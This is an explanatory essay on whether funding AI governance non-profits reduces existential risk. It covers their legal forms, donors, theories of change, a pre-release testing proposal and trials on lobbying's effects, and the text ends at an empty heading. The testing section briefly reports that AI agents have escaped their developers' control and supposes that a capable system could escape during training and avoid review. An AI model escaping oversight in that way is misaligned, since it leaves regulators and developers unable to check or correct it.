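# Do AI governance organisations reduce existential risk? The case for and against funding them

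## What are these organisations, and who pays for them?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some AI researchers and heads of AI companies think that advanced AI poses one. They worry mainly that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or that someone will use such systems to build a weapon, such as a pathogen engineered to cause a pandemic. They disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are.

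AI governance organisations are non-profits that try to change how governments or companies handle AI, through research, training, advice or advocacy. They differ from technical safety groups, whose staff study and modify the AI systems themselves. The same donors often fund both, which makes the funding figures harder to interpret than they look.

### Four kinds of organisation

Policy research institutes study and design rules and publish the results. GovAI, a London institute founded about ten years ago, is among the best known, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its work in some detail. One researcher, Luca Righetti, built a model that turns tests of an AI system's biological knowledge into an estimate of risk. In one scenario, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Under his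 model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reached similar middle estimates, with a lot of uncertainty. Another researcher compared the cost of a large data centre in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates and found little difference. Staff also comment on company safety frameworks, the policies AI developers publish on what safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Some go on secondment to the British technology ministry or the OECD.

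The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) focuses more on national security. Its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* describes work including memos on export controls, the rules that ban selling advanced AI chips abroad or require a licence to do so, and on the loophole that lets foreign customers rent the same chips remotely. IAPS staff also brief Congress, the executive branch and industry. CSET, at Georgetown University, works on similar topics, as does part of RAND, a much older and larger research organisation that studies many subjects besides AI.

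Horizon is the main American example of a placement and fellowship programme. Its staff select people with technical knowledge, train them, and find them places in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. Horizon pays for the fellows to spend a period there, doing whatever work the host office needs, which may or may not concern catastrophic risk.

Research institutes run fellowships too. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 three-month fellows (the director's note gives 74). About 60% of its alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. But the programme accepts fewer than one applicant in 200, and people who can get in might well have found such jobs anyway. Donors therefore can't work out the programme's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, from this figure alone.

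Direct advocacy groups try to persuade decision-makers to adopt a position. ControlAI's staff meet with legislators, brief them on the danger of AI far more capable than humans, and ask them to publicly support limits on it. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, backs particular bills, and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington. Staff at such groups typically spend their days drafting bill text, looking for sponsors, preparing testimony, or getting other groups to sign letters.

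Public campaigns aim at voters and the press. PauseAI organises volunteers to protest and contact their representatives, and asks for a halt to developing the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute is best known for its open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It also lobbies and makes grants, so these categories overlap.

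### What the law lets a donation do

In the United States, an organisation's legal form decides what it may do with a gift.

| Form | Are gifts tax-deductible? | Lobbying on legislation | Elections | Must it publish its donors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Yes | A limited amount | None for or against candidates | No, unless it is a private foundation |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | No | Unlimited | Some, if it is not the main activity | No |
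| Super PAC | No | Not its purpose | Unlimited, independently of candidates | Yes |

Charities face a tight limit on lobbying. Under the formula that many choose to follow, the allowance is 20% of the first $500,000 of spending and a smaller share of spending above that, falling in steps to 5%, with a cap of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $12 million a year could put about $750,000 into lobbying. But US tax law defines lobbying narrowly, as (roughly) urging legislators or the public to take a side on specific legislation, so a charity can publish a balanced analysis of a bill, or advise an agency on a regulation, without using any of the allowance.

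So the legal form that gives donors a tax deduction can do the least direct persuading. Large donors face further restrictions. A private foundation cannot earmark a grant for lobbying. Money in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives the tax deduction up front and pays out later, has to go to charitable purposes, so it cannot pay for election spending and is of little use to a lobbying group. This affects the new money described below, since staff of AI companies use such funds.

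IAPS is an example from the charity side. Its fiscal sponsor is Rethink Priorities, a 501(c)(3) think tank whose board oversees IAPS. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations, nor any that it believes might compromise its independence. It does take money from individuals, but it is unclear under this rule whether it could accept money from an engineer who has just sold shares in an AI company.

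### How large the field is

A September 2025 count lists 45 organisations doing non-technical work on AI safety, with 489 full-time staff between them. The matching list of technical groups has 70 entries and 645 people. The 489 figure could be too high or too low. It includes three government bodies and the policy staff of two AI companies, without which about 380 people remain. It also includes broad academic centres where only some of the staff work on advanced AI. But it omits RAND, Horizon and Americans for Responsible Innovation. It is probably best to say only that these organisations employ several hundred people, most of them researchers. By comparison, the UN climate convention had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers by 2025.

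The number has surely risen since. GovAI grew from around 30 to 40 full-time staff during 2025 and spent $11.9 million, almost double its 2024 spending and about 60% of it on staff. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which researches legal questions, grew from 20 to 28 staff in the same year and expected to grow a further 50% in 2026, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The available figure for IAPS is older. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $3.0 million, an amount it last updated in July 2024.

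These budgets are small relative to the AI industry. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it took in about as much every hour and a half as GovAI spends in a year.

### Who pays

The largest funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It researches and recommends grants, funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, held about $10 billion in assets last November, according to Observer, and the couple have given away more than $5 billion.

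Coefficient Giving's AI funding has grown very fast. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. This growth seems to have surprised even its chief executive, Alexander Berger, who had warned that March in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

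The $1 billion covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people for the field) as well as AI governance. Technical safety research alone took $157 million in 2025. If the $351 million includes that sum, at most $194 million went to everything else, including governance. The big 2026 grants that Coefficient Giving describes also favour technical work. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. The grant closest to governance is $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress that policymakers use. Coefficient has also hired a new head for its AI policy work in Washington, so governance's share may grow.

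The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is smaller and asks outside "recommenders" to read applications and propose grants. One recommender described three rounds in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025). In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applications. By 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support, and he relied on rules of thumb because he had no time to investigate them all seriously. The other recurring funder is Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and also makes its own grants. GovAI lists all three among its 2025 funders, and an organisation in this field that fails to convince any of them has few other sources of funding.

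### The money from AI company shares

Much more money may be coming. Many early employees of AI companies intend to give away a large part of their shares, which are hard to sell until the companies list on the stock market. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told the journalist Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend around $40 billion a year, four to five times as much as the Gates Foundation. Fortune (2026) cites a lower estimate by Forbes, of roughly $300 billion over several years, and puts all American charitable giving in 2025 at $617.2 billion.

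Those estimates cover every cause, from malaria to farm animals. Nobody knows what share AI governance would get, and Berger says he has "basically no idea" how much will reach his own organisation. But the field is so small that even a tiny share would greatly expand it. One per cent of $40 billion (an arbitrary share, used only to show scale) would pay for more than thirty organisations the size of GovAI.

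Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it sold about 980 million of them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all share options and the like, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The lock-up, the period in which existing holders may not sell, matters more for charities. It lasts up to 180 days for most holders, or until about mid-May 2027, and up to a year for the co-founders and the largest holders. Employees other than the founders, however, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

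The founders' money is therefore likely to come late. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge 80% of Wealth to Philanthropy* (2026) valued the pledge at around $20 billion in January, well before the listing, but that figure is second-hand. The pledge is also to philanthropy in general, so it doesn't commit the founders to funding AI governance.

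There seems to be no public count of gifts made since the listing, and a count would not show much yet because of the lock-up. Some money was already coming from outside the Moskovitz fortune. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors across all causes, more than double the year before. The clearer effect so far is that funders are spending in anticipation of new gifts. Coefficient Giving says it is making grants faster partly so that organisations, which need time to hire and plan, are ready when new donors appear. For the same reason, it is looking for founders of new groups through *Project Tailwind* (2026). It says it is now limited by staff time.

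Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. A fall in AI shares would shrink the watchdogs' budgets, and a donor whose fortune is in Anthropic stock has an interest in how governments treat Anthropic. The argument overstates the current dependence, since about four-fifths of the money Coefficient directed in 2025 still came from Good Ventures, but it looks plausible as a forecast for 2027 and 2028.

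### What a sceptic might mean

People have different reasons for doubting that this money lowers existential risk. Some think officials and companies would have done much the same without these organisations. To answer them, a supporter has to find a law, standard or company policy that came out differently because of an organisation's work.

Other sceptics accept that these organisations have influence but deny that it affects existential risk. An institute might change how a labour ministry measures job losses from AI, or where companies build data centres, without changing the chance of extinction. Answering this objection requires an argument that a particular rule would make a particular kind of catastrophe less likely, not just a list of policy wins.

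Others think these organisations' influence raises the risk. For example, warnings about powerful AI might convince governments to build it before their rivals do. Such an organisation would be net-negative, meaning that it raises the risk more than it reduces it.

These views could easily each be right about different groups that the same donor supports, but they cannot all be right about the same group, since a group that nobody listens to can hardly make matters worse. A donor who supports groups with no influence, or none that matters for extinction, has wasted some money. If the groups' influence raises the risk, the donation does harm, and it does more harm when a group is good at its job.

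## How is their work supposed to lower the risk?

Supporters of AI governance organisations argue that technical research isn't enough on its own. Even if engineers discover how to make advanced AI safe, companies still have to use the discovery. Doing so will probably require sacrifices, such as months of testing, computing power, or a feature that customers wanted. A company that makes these sacrifices while its rivals don't may lose business to them.

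Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend three months testing a new model. If both test, each values the result at 3. If both skip testing, each values it at 2. If only one skips, it gets 4 and its rival gets 1. Whatever the other company does, each gains a point by skipping, so both skip and end up with 2, although both would prefer 3. A law that fines skipping by more than one point makes testing the better choice for both. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise argues that all companies invest less in safety than they would like, and that none gains much on the others by doing so.

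Even a company without rivals might spend too little on safety, because many of the possible harms would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a standard market failure.

The theory is stronger than the evidence for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes a lack of direct studies of safety spending in the AI market, so it relies on economic theory and studies of other industries. It also points out that a company may lose its users' trust if it releases a dangerous model, which gives it a reason to be careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market where one company supplies a language model and several others build competing products on it. Competition generally leads the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's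 profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it captures only part of the value its safety work creates. Governance organisations mostly want rules for such suppliers, so this result gives them some support, though the paper concerns harms like toxic output and misinformation rather than extinction.

*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each called for tighter rules and cited their own companies' decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. If two leading competitors can pause voluntarily, competition doesn't force every company to skip every precaution. But a company that is further behind or has less money might not do the same.

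### Research as preparation

If companies need binding rules, someone has to design them and someone in power has to adopt them. In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who founded GovAI, gave an influential account of how research helps with this. Researchers first build up what he calls assets, which include technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, and competent advisers with the credibility and connections to be heard. Perhaps years later, those assets help a head of state, general, diplomat or chief executive make a better decision when a great deal depends on it.

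Dafoe contrasts this with the "product model", in which a funder pays for a written answer to a specific question. Vaccine research fits this model well, because the funder wants a usable vaccine and can see whether one appears. Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written answer, in what researchers learn, the standing they earn, and the people they train. For technical safety research, he thought the written answer's share of the value was higher but still less than half, and he doesn't derive either figure.

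Dafoe argues that nobody can foresee the details of the decisions that will matter. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his sketch of their dangers helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate an arms race. But when governments discussed international control of nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on things no early plan could have covered, such as Soviet espionage, the technical details of making bombs, and the characters of a few officials. The most serious American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, depended on the technical skill of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that a plan written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail", but that the people who worked on it will be better prepared to write the plan eventually needed.

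The example is less encouraging than Dafoe suggests, because some very good experts had access to those in power in 1946 and international control still failed.

His model is also hard to test. If most of the value is readiness for some future decision, a donor can't tell whether money spent on papers nobody has read was wasted. The researchers who wrote them might advise a president in 2029, or might never be consulted. Dafoe's own career fits the model. He left GovAI for Google DeepMind and told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that his advice has more effect from inside the company, where he understands the decisions its leaders face.

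Dafoe adds that the product model becomes more appropriate as problems become clearer and need a written solution. This qualification matters more now than it did in 2020, because legislators who are drafting AI bills this month need usable text more than they need a wiser generation of researchers.

### A precedent, and the search for goals

Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, opens *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) with a more encouraging nuclear example. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, more than 27,000 nuclear weapons were at risk of theft or sale. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force, and Ash Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary, wrote a report for it with colleagues. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar shortly before publication. Nunn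 later recalled that the report had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar built a consensus among senators within three to four weeks. Carter stayed behind after one meeting to help draft the bill. By 2013 the programme it created, usually called Nunn-Lugar, had helped to eliminate 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

The story shows that foundations can pay for policy work that greatly reduces a catastrophic risk. It is less clear how much the foundations' money changed. By Carter's own account, which Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, the two senators and their staff were already "working on a similar scheme". So the report may have sped up a law that would have passed anyway, although speed mattered a lot in 1991. Nunn-Lugar was also politically easier in one respect, because the United States paid other countries to give up weapons and no large American industry had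 to accept limits on its main product. Muehlhauser uses the case only as an example of what technology governance can achieve, not as evidence that AI risks resemble loose warheads.

Carter's group knew it wanted to secure and dismantle the weapons. Muehlhauser's main difficulty was that AI had no equivalent goal. He looked for "intermediate goals", things a grantee could achieve that would clearly improve the eventual outcome, and found it hard to name any. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase the risk by shifting AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

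Muehlhauser uses an example to show how this uncertainty lowers a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value drops to 40 − 20 = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000. A donor who aims for rare, large successes can tolerate many grants that do nothing, but not many that do harm. Muehlhauser encountered this problem more often in AI governance than in technical safety.

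Muehlhauser (2021) was blunter in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. He refers to "the few intermediate goals" that his team considered clearly worth pursuing, such as some lines of alignment research and wider awareness of how hard it is to be confident that complex AI systems are safe. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, he found very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm. They didn't even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer.

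A commenter with experience of long-term planning in government thought Muehlhauser was too pessimistic. The commenter argued that almost nobody had seriously tried to set intermediate goals, and that some were easy to find, such as making sure that officials with influence over AI are well equipped to decide. Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, and that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already agree. Some of his colleagues objected even to the goal of better-equipped officials, mostly because they doubted it would be decisive. The field still seemed to disagree about its aims in late 2022, when Rethink Priorities, the think tank that sponsors IAPS, surveyed knowledgeable people about 53 possible goals. Its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people how they would feel about funding for each goal, and 107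 replied.

Muehlhauser therefore gave advice close to Dafoe's in 2021, which was that people should build up skills and credibility for an "AI crunch time", when governments and companies would make the most important decisions. He guessed that it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. If it has already begun, the case for using what the field has built, rather than patiently preparing, is stronger than it was in 2021.

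Muehlhauser thinks the United States generally regulates too much, but in April 2023 he published 12 ideas for US policy that he tentatively expected to reduce existential risk. Several would let the government see and control who builds the most capable systems, known as frontier models, by tracking advanced chips, licensing large clusters of them, licensing the development of frontier models, controlling the export of those models, and requiring security features on chips. Others would regulate developers directly through safety tests with some independent auditing, stricter information security, incident reports, clearer legal liability, and a means of shutting down large computing clusters quickly. The government would also pay for research on AI safety and defensive information security, and relax competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety.

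He warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them could prove net-negative, and that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail to implement immediately. Some have since appeared in legislative text. In June 2026 Representative Latta of Ohio drafted an amendment that would exempt AI developers from competition law when they agree to delay or limit a model to reduce security risks. The amendment would address the problem of the two companies in another way, by letting them promise each other that they will test.

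### One proposal, from paper to lower risk

This autumn, legislators have discussed mandatory testing before release more than any other idea on Muehlhauser's list, so it is a good example to follow through each step.

The first step is to design a regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one version, "release gate" regulation. Companies first share the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies later run tests too, and a regulator eventually decides whether a company may deploy a high-risk model. If the tests don't show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator can demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. For this to lower the risk, the tests have to detect dangerous abilities. If they don't, a dangerous model passes and people trust it more than before. Someone also has to decide what result is bad enough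 to stop a release. GovAI has tried to address this problem with a model of epidemic risk, but the model's wide uncertainty shows that the problem is far from settled.

Next, someone in government has to take up the design. In Dafoe's terms, a legislator's aide needs either the paper or, more usefully, an author who can answer questions. This step can fail because no official reads the work, and there is a separate literature on whether research reaches policymakers at all. It can also appear to succeed when the institutes made no difference. A New Jersey congressman, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and Anthropic have all proposed some form of testing or independent evaluation, but they might have done so without the institutes.

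Then the proposal has to become law without losing the parts that matter, which hasn't happened at federal level. Several bipartisan bills would require tests before deployment, but none had passed by late November, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026). The country instead has President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register). Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, but this section explicitly authorises no mandatory licence or clearance. Even this order was uncertain, since Trump had declined to sign an earlier version in May, as PBS reported.

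Bills can also be weaker than they first appear. Representative Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make developers submit covered models to the National Security Agency for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. But the developer could deploy the model anyway if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it found a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and a judge ordered the suspension. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival House bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

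A federal law might also replace stronger state rules, which is known as preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would both give Washington the power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Supporters of testing have to weigh what the federal rule would add against the state rules it would replace.

The agency enforcing a law needs skilled staff, security clearances and access to the models, and governments often lack at least one of these. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations have neither the capacity nor the clearances to replace government reviewers, but his bill would let a model through if an understaffed agency missed its deadline. Most outside evaluators of frontier models have not been able to examine developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*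 (2026), so they can't easily judge whether a company's internal safeguards are good enough. Secrecy also makes enforcement hard to check. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished the framework in August without disclosing the document or the metrics. California has a frontier AI law in force, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats the state's choices in implementing it as a separate policy problem.

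The tests must then change what a company does. A developer that would have held back a dangerous model behaves the same with or without the law, so the law's benefit comes from less careful developers. They also have the most reason to tune a model just enough to pass the test. And a review before release comes too late if the harm happens earlier. AI agents have already escaped their developers' control this year. If a far more capable system did so during training, its developer might never submit it for review. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* allows for tests during training, but a law limited to releases would not cover harm that happens before then.

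Finally, the change in the company's behaviour has to make extinction less likely. That depends partly on what the reviewers look for. The executive order's classified benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities. Gottheimer's bill, as MeriTalk describes it, adds chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Neither seems to cover a model's tendency to escape human control, which is what many people in this field fear most. Senator Cantwell's framework does include loss of control, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). The effect on risk also depends on developers elsewhere. If an American company waits 60 days and a foreign competitor with weaker safeguards catches up, the law may leave the risk unchanged or even increase it.

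A long chain of steps can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to. If each of these six steps had a 70% chance of going well, given that the earlier ones had, the chain would succeed about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). At 50% each, it would succeed less than 2% of the time. These probabilities are invented, and proponents fairly reply that a law can partly succeed and that an institute that fails with one proposal keeps its staff and contacts for the next. They add that even a small reduction in risk is worth a lot when everyone alive could die.

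Supporters and critics agree that some of these steps are hard, because Congress is slow and agencies struggle to hire. They disagree much more about whether papers influence decision-makers, since critics doubt that officials read or need the work. The last step is the most disputed. Muehlhauser's colleagues all took existential risk seriously but still couldn't agree on which policies would reduce it.

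### The argument from neglect

Proponents also argue that this work is worth funding because so few people do it. The first people to enter a field can choose the best projects, which leaves less valuable ones for those who join later. A common simplification is that the value of a field's work grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it. An extra person would then add about five times as much value in a field of 100 as in a field of 500.

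Dafoe called AI governance "relatively neglected" in 2020. Muehlhauser estimated in 2021 that only a few thousand people in the world were primarily longtermists, meaning people who give great weight to humanity's distant future. He compared them with the roughly 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States. He estimated that even fewer longtermists had the skills to work on AI governance.

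Neglect isn't always a sign of opportunity. Muehlhauser gave understandable reasons why most people in AI governance did not focus on the most extreme outcomes: the problems are speculative, hard to forecast, and perhaps impossible to make progress on until later. If progress does have to wait, an extra researcher adds little, however few there are. The argument from neglect is also about a shortage of people, while donors supply money, and in 2021 Muehlhauser had more money than good places to spend it. The fierce competition for GovAI's fellowships suggests that willing beginners are no longer scarce, though there may be a shortage of experienced people to train and manage them.

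The field is larger now, and many more politicians are interested. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), voters named AI and data centres as a major influence in November's elections, and more than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. AI companies also lobby heavily, so an extra advocate may offset some of that lobbying as well as do work that nobody else is doing. Under the logarithmic rule, though, the value of an extra person depends on how many people already work on the same problem. Hundreds of people may be working on AI policy while very few are studying how a government tester would recognise a model likely to escape control.

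## Does research or lobbying change policy in general?

Social scientists have tested one step of this chain fairly directly, by studying whether officials act on what researchers and lobbyists tell them. The best studies are randomised trials, in which researchers randomly choose which officials will hear from an advocate, then compare them with the rest. Any later difference between the groups is therefore probably due to the contact rather than, say, to advocates visiting politicians who already agree with them. None of the trials below concerns AI.

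### Telling officials what research found

The most encouraging trial comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities that held a convention for incoming mayors in 2016. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, while another 937 got no invitation. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Interviewers who didn't know which group a town belonged to phoned its officials 15 to 24 months later. In the uninvited group, 31.7% of towns sent reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by 10.3 percentage points, or about a third.

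This is a large effect for 45 minutes, but the standard error is 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 21 points. The estimate also applies only to mayors who chose to come. Averaged over everyone invited, the effect is about 4 points (10.3 × 0.379), which is closer to what a research institute achieves by inviting people to a briefing.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 Brazilian officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials would give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn a result, and they moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter didn't change theirs. So a lack of interest in research doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, at least in Brazilian local government.

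The researchers chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, easy to send, and not obviously politically sensitive. They acknowledge that this probably made it easier for changed beliefs to lead to changed policy. Brazilian mayors also have a lot of personal power over such decisions.

Even cheap and popular measures often aren't adopted. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. Each trial tested a new letter or email on some of a city's residents, for example to get them to pay overdue fines. City staff had helped design the trials, the evidence came from their own city, and the change cost very little, yet the cities adopted the new wording only 27% of the time.

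The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the versions that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had apparently done worse than the alternative. Whether the city had already been sending a similar letter mattered much more. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they already sent a similar letter, but in only 6 of 52 (12%) when the letter was new. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia, since staff can easily reword a letter that goes out anyway, while someone has to set up a new mailing and keep it going. When they asked city employees what would help most, employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

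The comparison between old and new letters isn't randomised, and 21 cases is a small number, but the gap remains when DellaVigna and colleagues compare letters within the same city. If AI policy follows the same pattern, a paper on why a new rule is needed may achieve less than a proposal to amend a rule that an office already enforces. That would favour work on export controls, which already have a licensing system, over work on testing before release, which mostly needs new systems.

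### Asking legislators for support

Research institutes mostly hope that officials will use what they write, while advocacy groups ask officials directly for their support. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with three real lobbyists in two state legislatures. In one, a disabled veteran with good contacts in a southern statehouse briefed legislators in their offices about bills to help veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list. The other three experiments each involved about 200 legislators, and in these, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators about student aid or building grants and asked them to tweet their support.

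The lobbying did not work in any of the experiments. In three of them, the legislators the lobbyist targeted were 1 to 3 points less supportive than the others. In the last experiment, no legislator in either group tweeted about the programme.

The veterans experiment had a more hopeful result when a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to a different set of legislators, who became about 4 points more likely to cosponsor a bill. (The raw gap was over 10 points, but by chance the staffer had drawn an easier set of bills.) Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators do use policy information but are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist. The experiment used only one staffer, although an earlier trial with the same person found a similar effect. This gives some support to Horizon's approach of placing trained people inside congressional offices. But the staffer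 worked for the legislature, and members might treat a fellow paid by an outside donor more like a lobbyist.

The three lobbyists already had strong relationships in their legislatures. This weakens but does not remove the objection, which lobbyists will raise, that one or two contacts are not a fair test because the value of lobbying comes from relationships that last for years. A better objection is that a tweet is a minor favour that many legislators may not bother with, whatever they think of the policy. Camp and colleagues also describe an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbying did change legislators' public positions, but only when the lobbyist took a legislator's aide to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol building.

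Messages from voters seem to do better. In 2009 the political scientist Daniel Bergan published a trial in which supporters of a bill emailed a random selection of New Hampshire legislators. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that reviews this research, about three emails per legislator raised votes for the bill by 20 percentage points, though one of its footnotes gives the figure as 12. Bergan suggested that phone calls might work even better, in a conclusion reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). A later trial in Michigan didn't support this. Legislators there got 22, 33 or 65 calls, which Bergan (2015) reports made them 11 to 12 per cent more likely to support the bill. Those who got 65 calls seem to have responded no more than those who got 22, but the trial was too small to be sure.

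Each of these trials covered one bill in one state, and a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. Members of Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* extrapolates from the trials and estimates that changing the outcome of one vote in Congress would take about 2.2 million messages and cost $58 million, mostly in volunteers' time. That is about 4,100 messages per member, or three to four weeks of ordinary mail. The essay's 90% range for the cost runs from $4 million to $500 million, so the estimate is of limited use to a donor.

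Mass messaging may also have become less effective. Producing ten thousand emails now costs a group about as much as producing a hundred, according to *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*. Groups have sent legislators so many duplicates and form letters that their offices have had to find new ways to process and interpret them. Bergan's New Hampshire emails are more than fifteen years old, so the same campaign might achieve less today.

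### Money, access and federal fights

Donors get better access to politicians. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted members of the House to cosponsor a ban on a chemical. The group emailed 191 congressional offices asking them to meet some of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. Emails to a random third of the offices described these members as "local campaign donors", while the other emails described them as constituents. Of the 64 offices told about donors, 8 (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 3 of the other 127 (2.4%).

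The donor label led to meetings with more senior people, but not to more meetings overall. About 52% of the offices that heard about donors agreed to some kind of meeting, compared with 57% of the others. It's unclear whether the more senior meetings achieved anything. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and the bill never came to a vote. Kalla and Broockman say they can conclude little from this about how contributions affect legislation.

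Studies of policy outcomes have to do without randomisation. The best known is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists, which followed a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, each for about four years. According to the summary in *Writing Your Representatives*, neither lobbying budgets nor campaign contributions predicted which side would win. Baumgartner and his colleagues were wary of this result, because spending on opposite sides might cancel out and rich groups often end up in the same coalition as poor ones. By the end of the study, policy hadn't changed on most of the issues, but where it had, the change was usually large.

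Baumgartner's study is probably the closest of these to AI legislation in Congress, where well-funded opponents fight over large stakes. It suggests that defenders of the status quo usually win, so groups should find it harder to pass new rules than to stop the repeal of old ones. It also suggests that a small budget is less of a handicap than one might expect.

### Changing voters' minds

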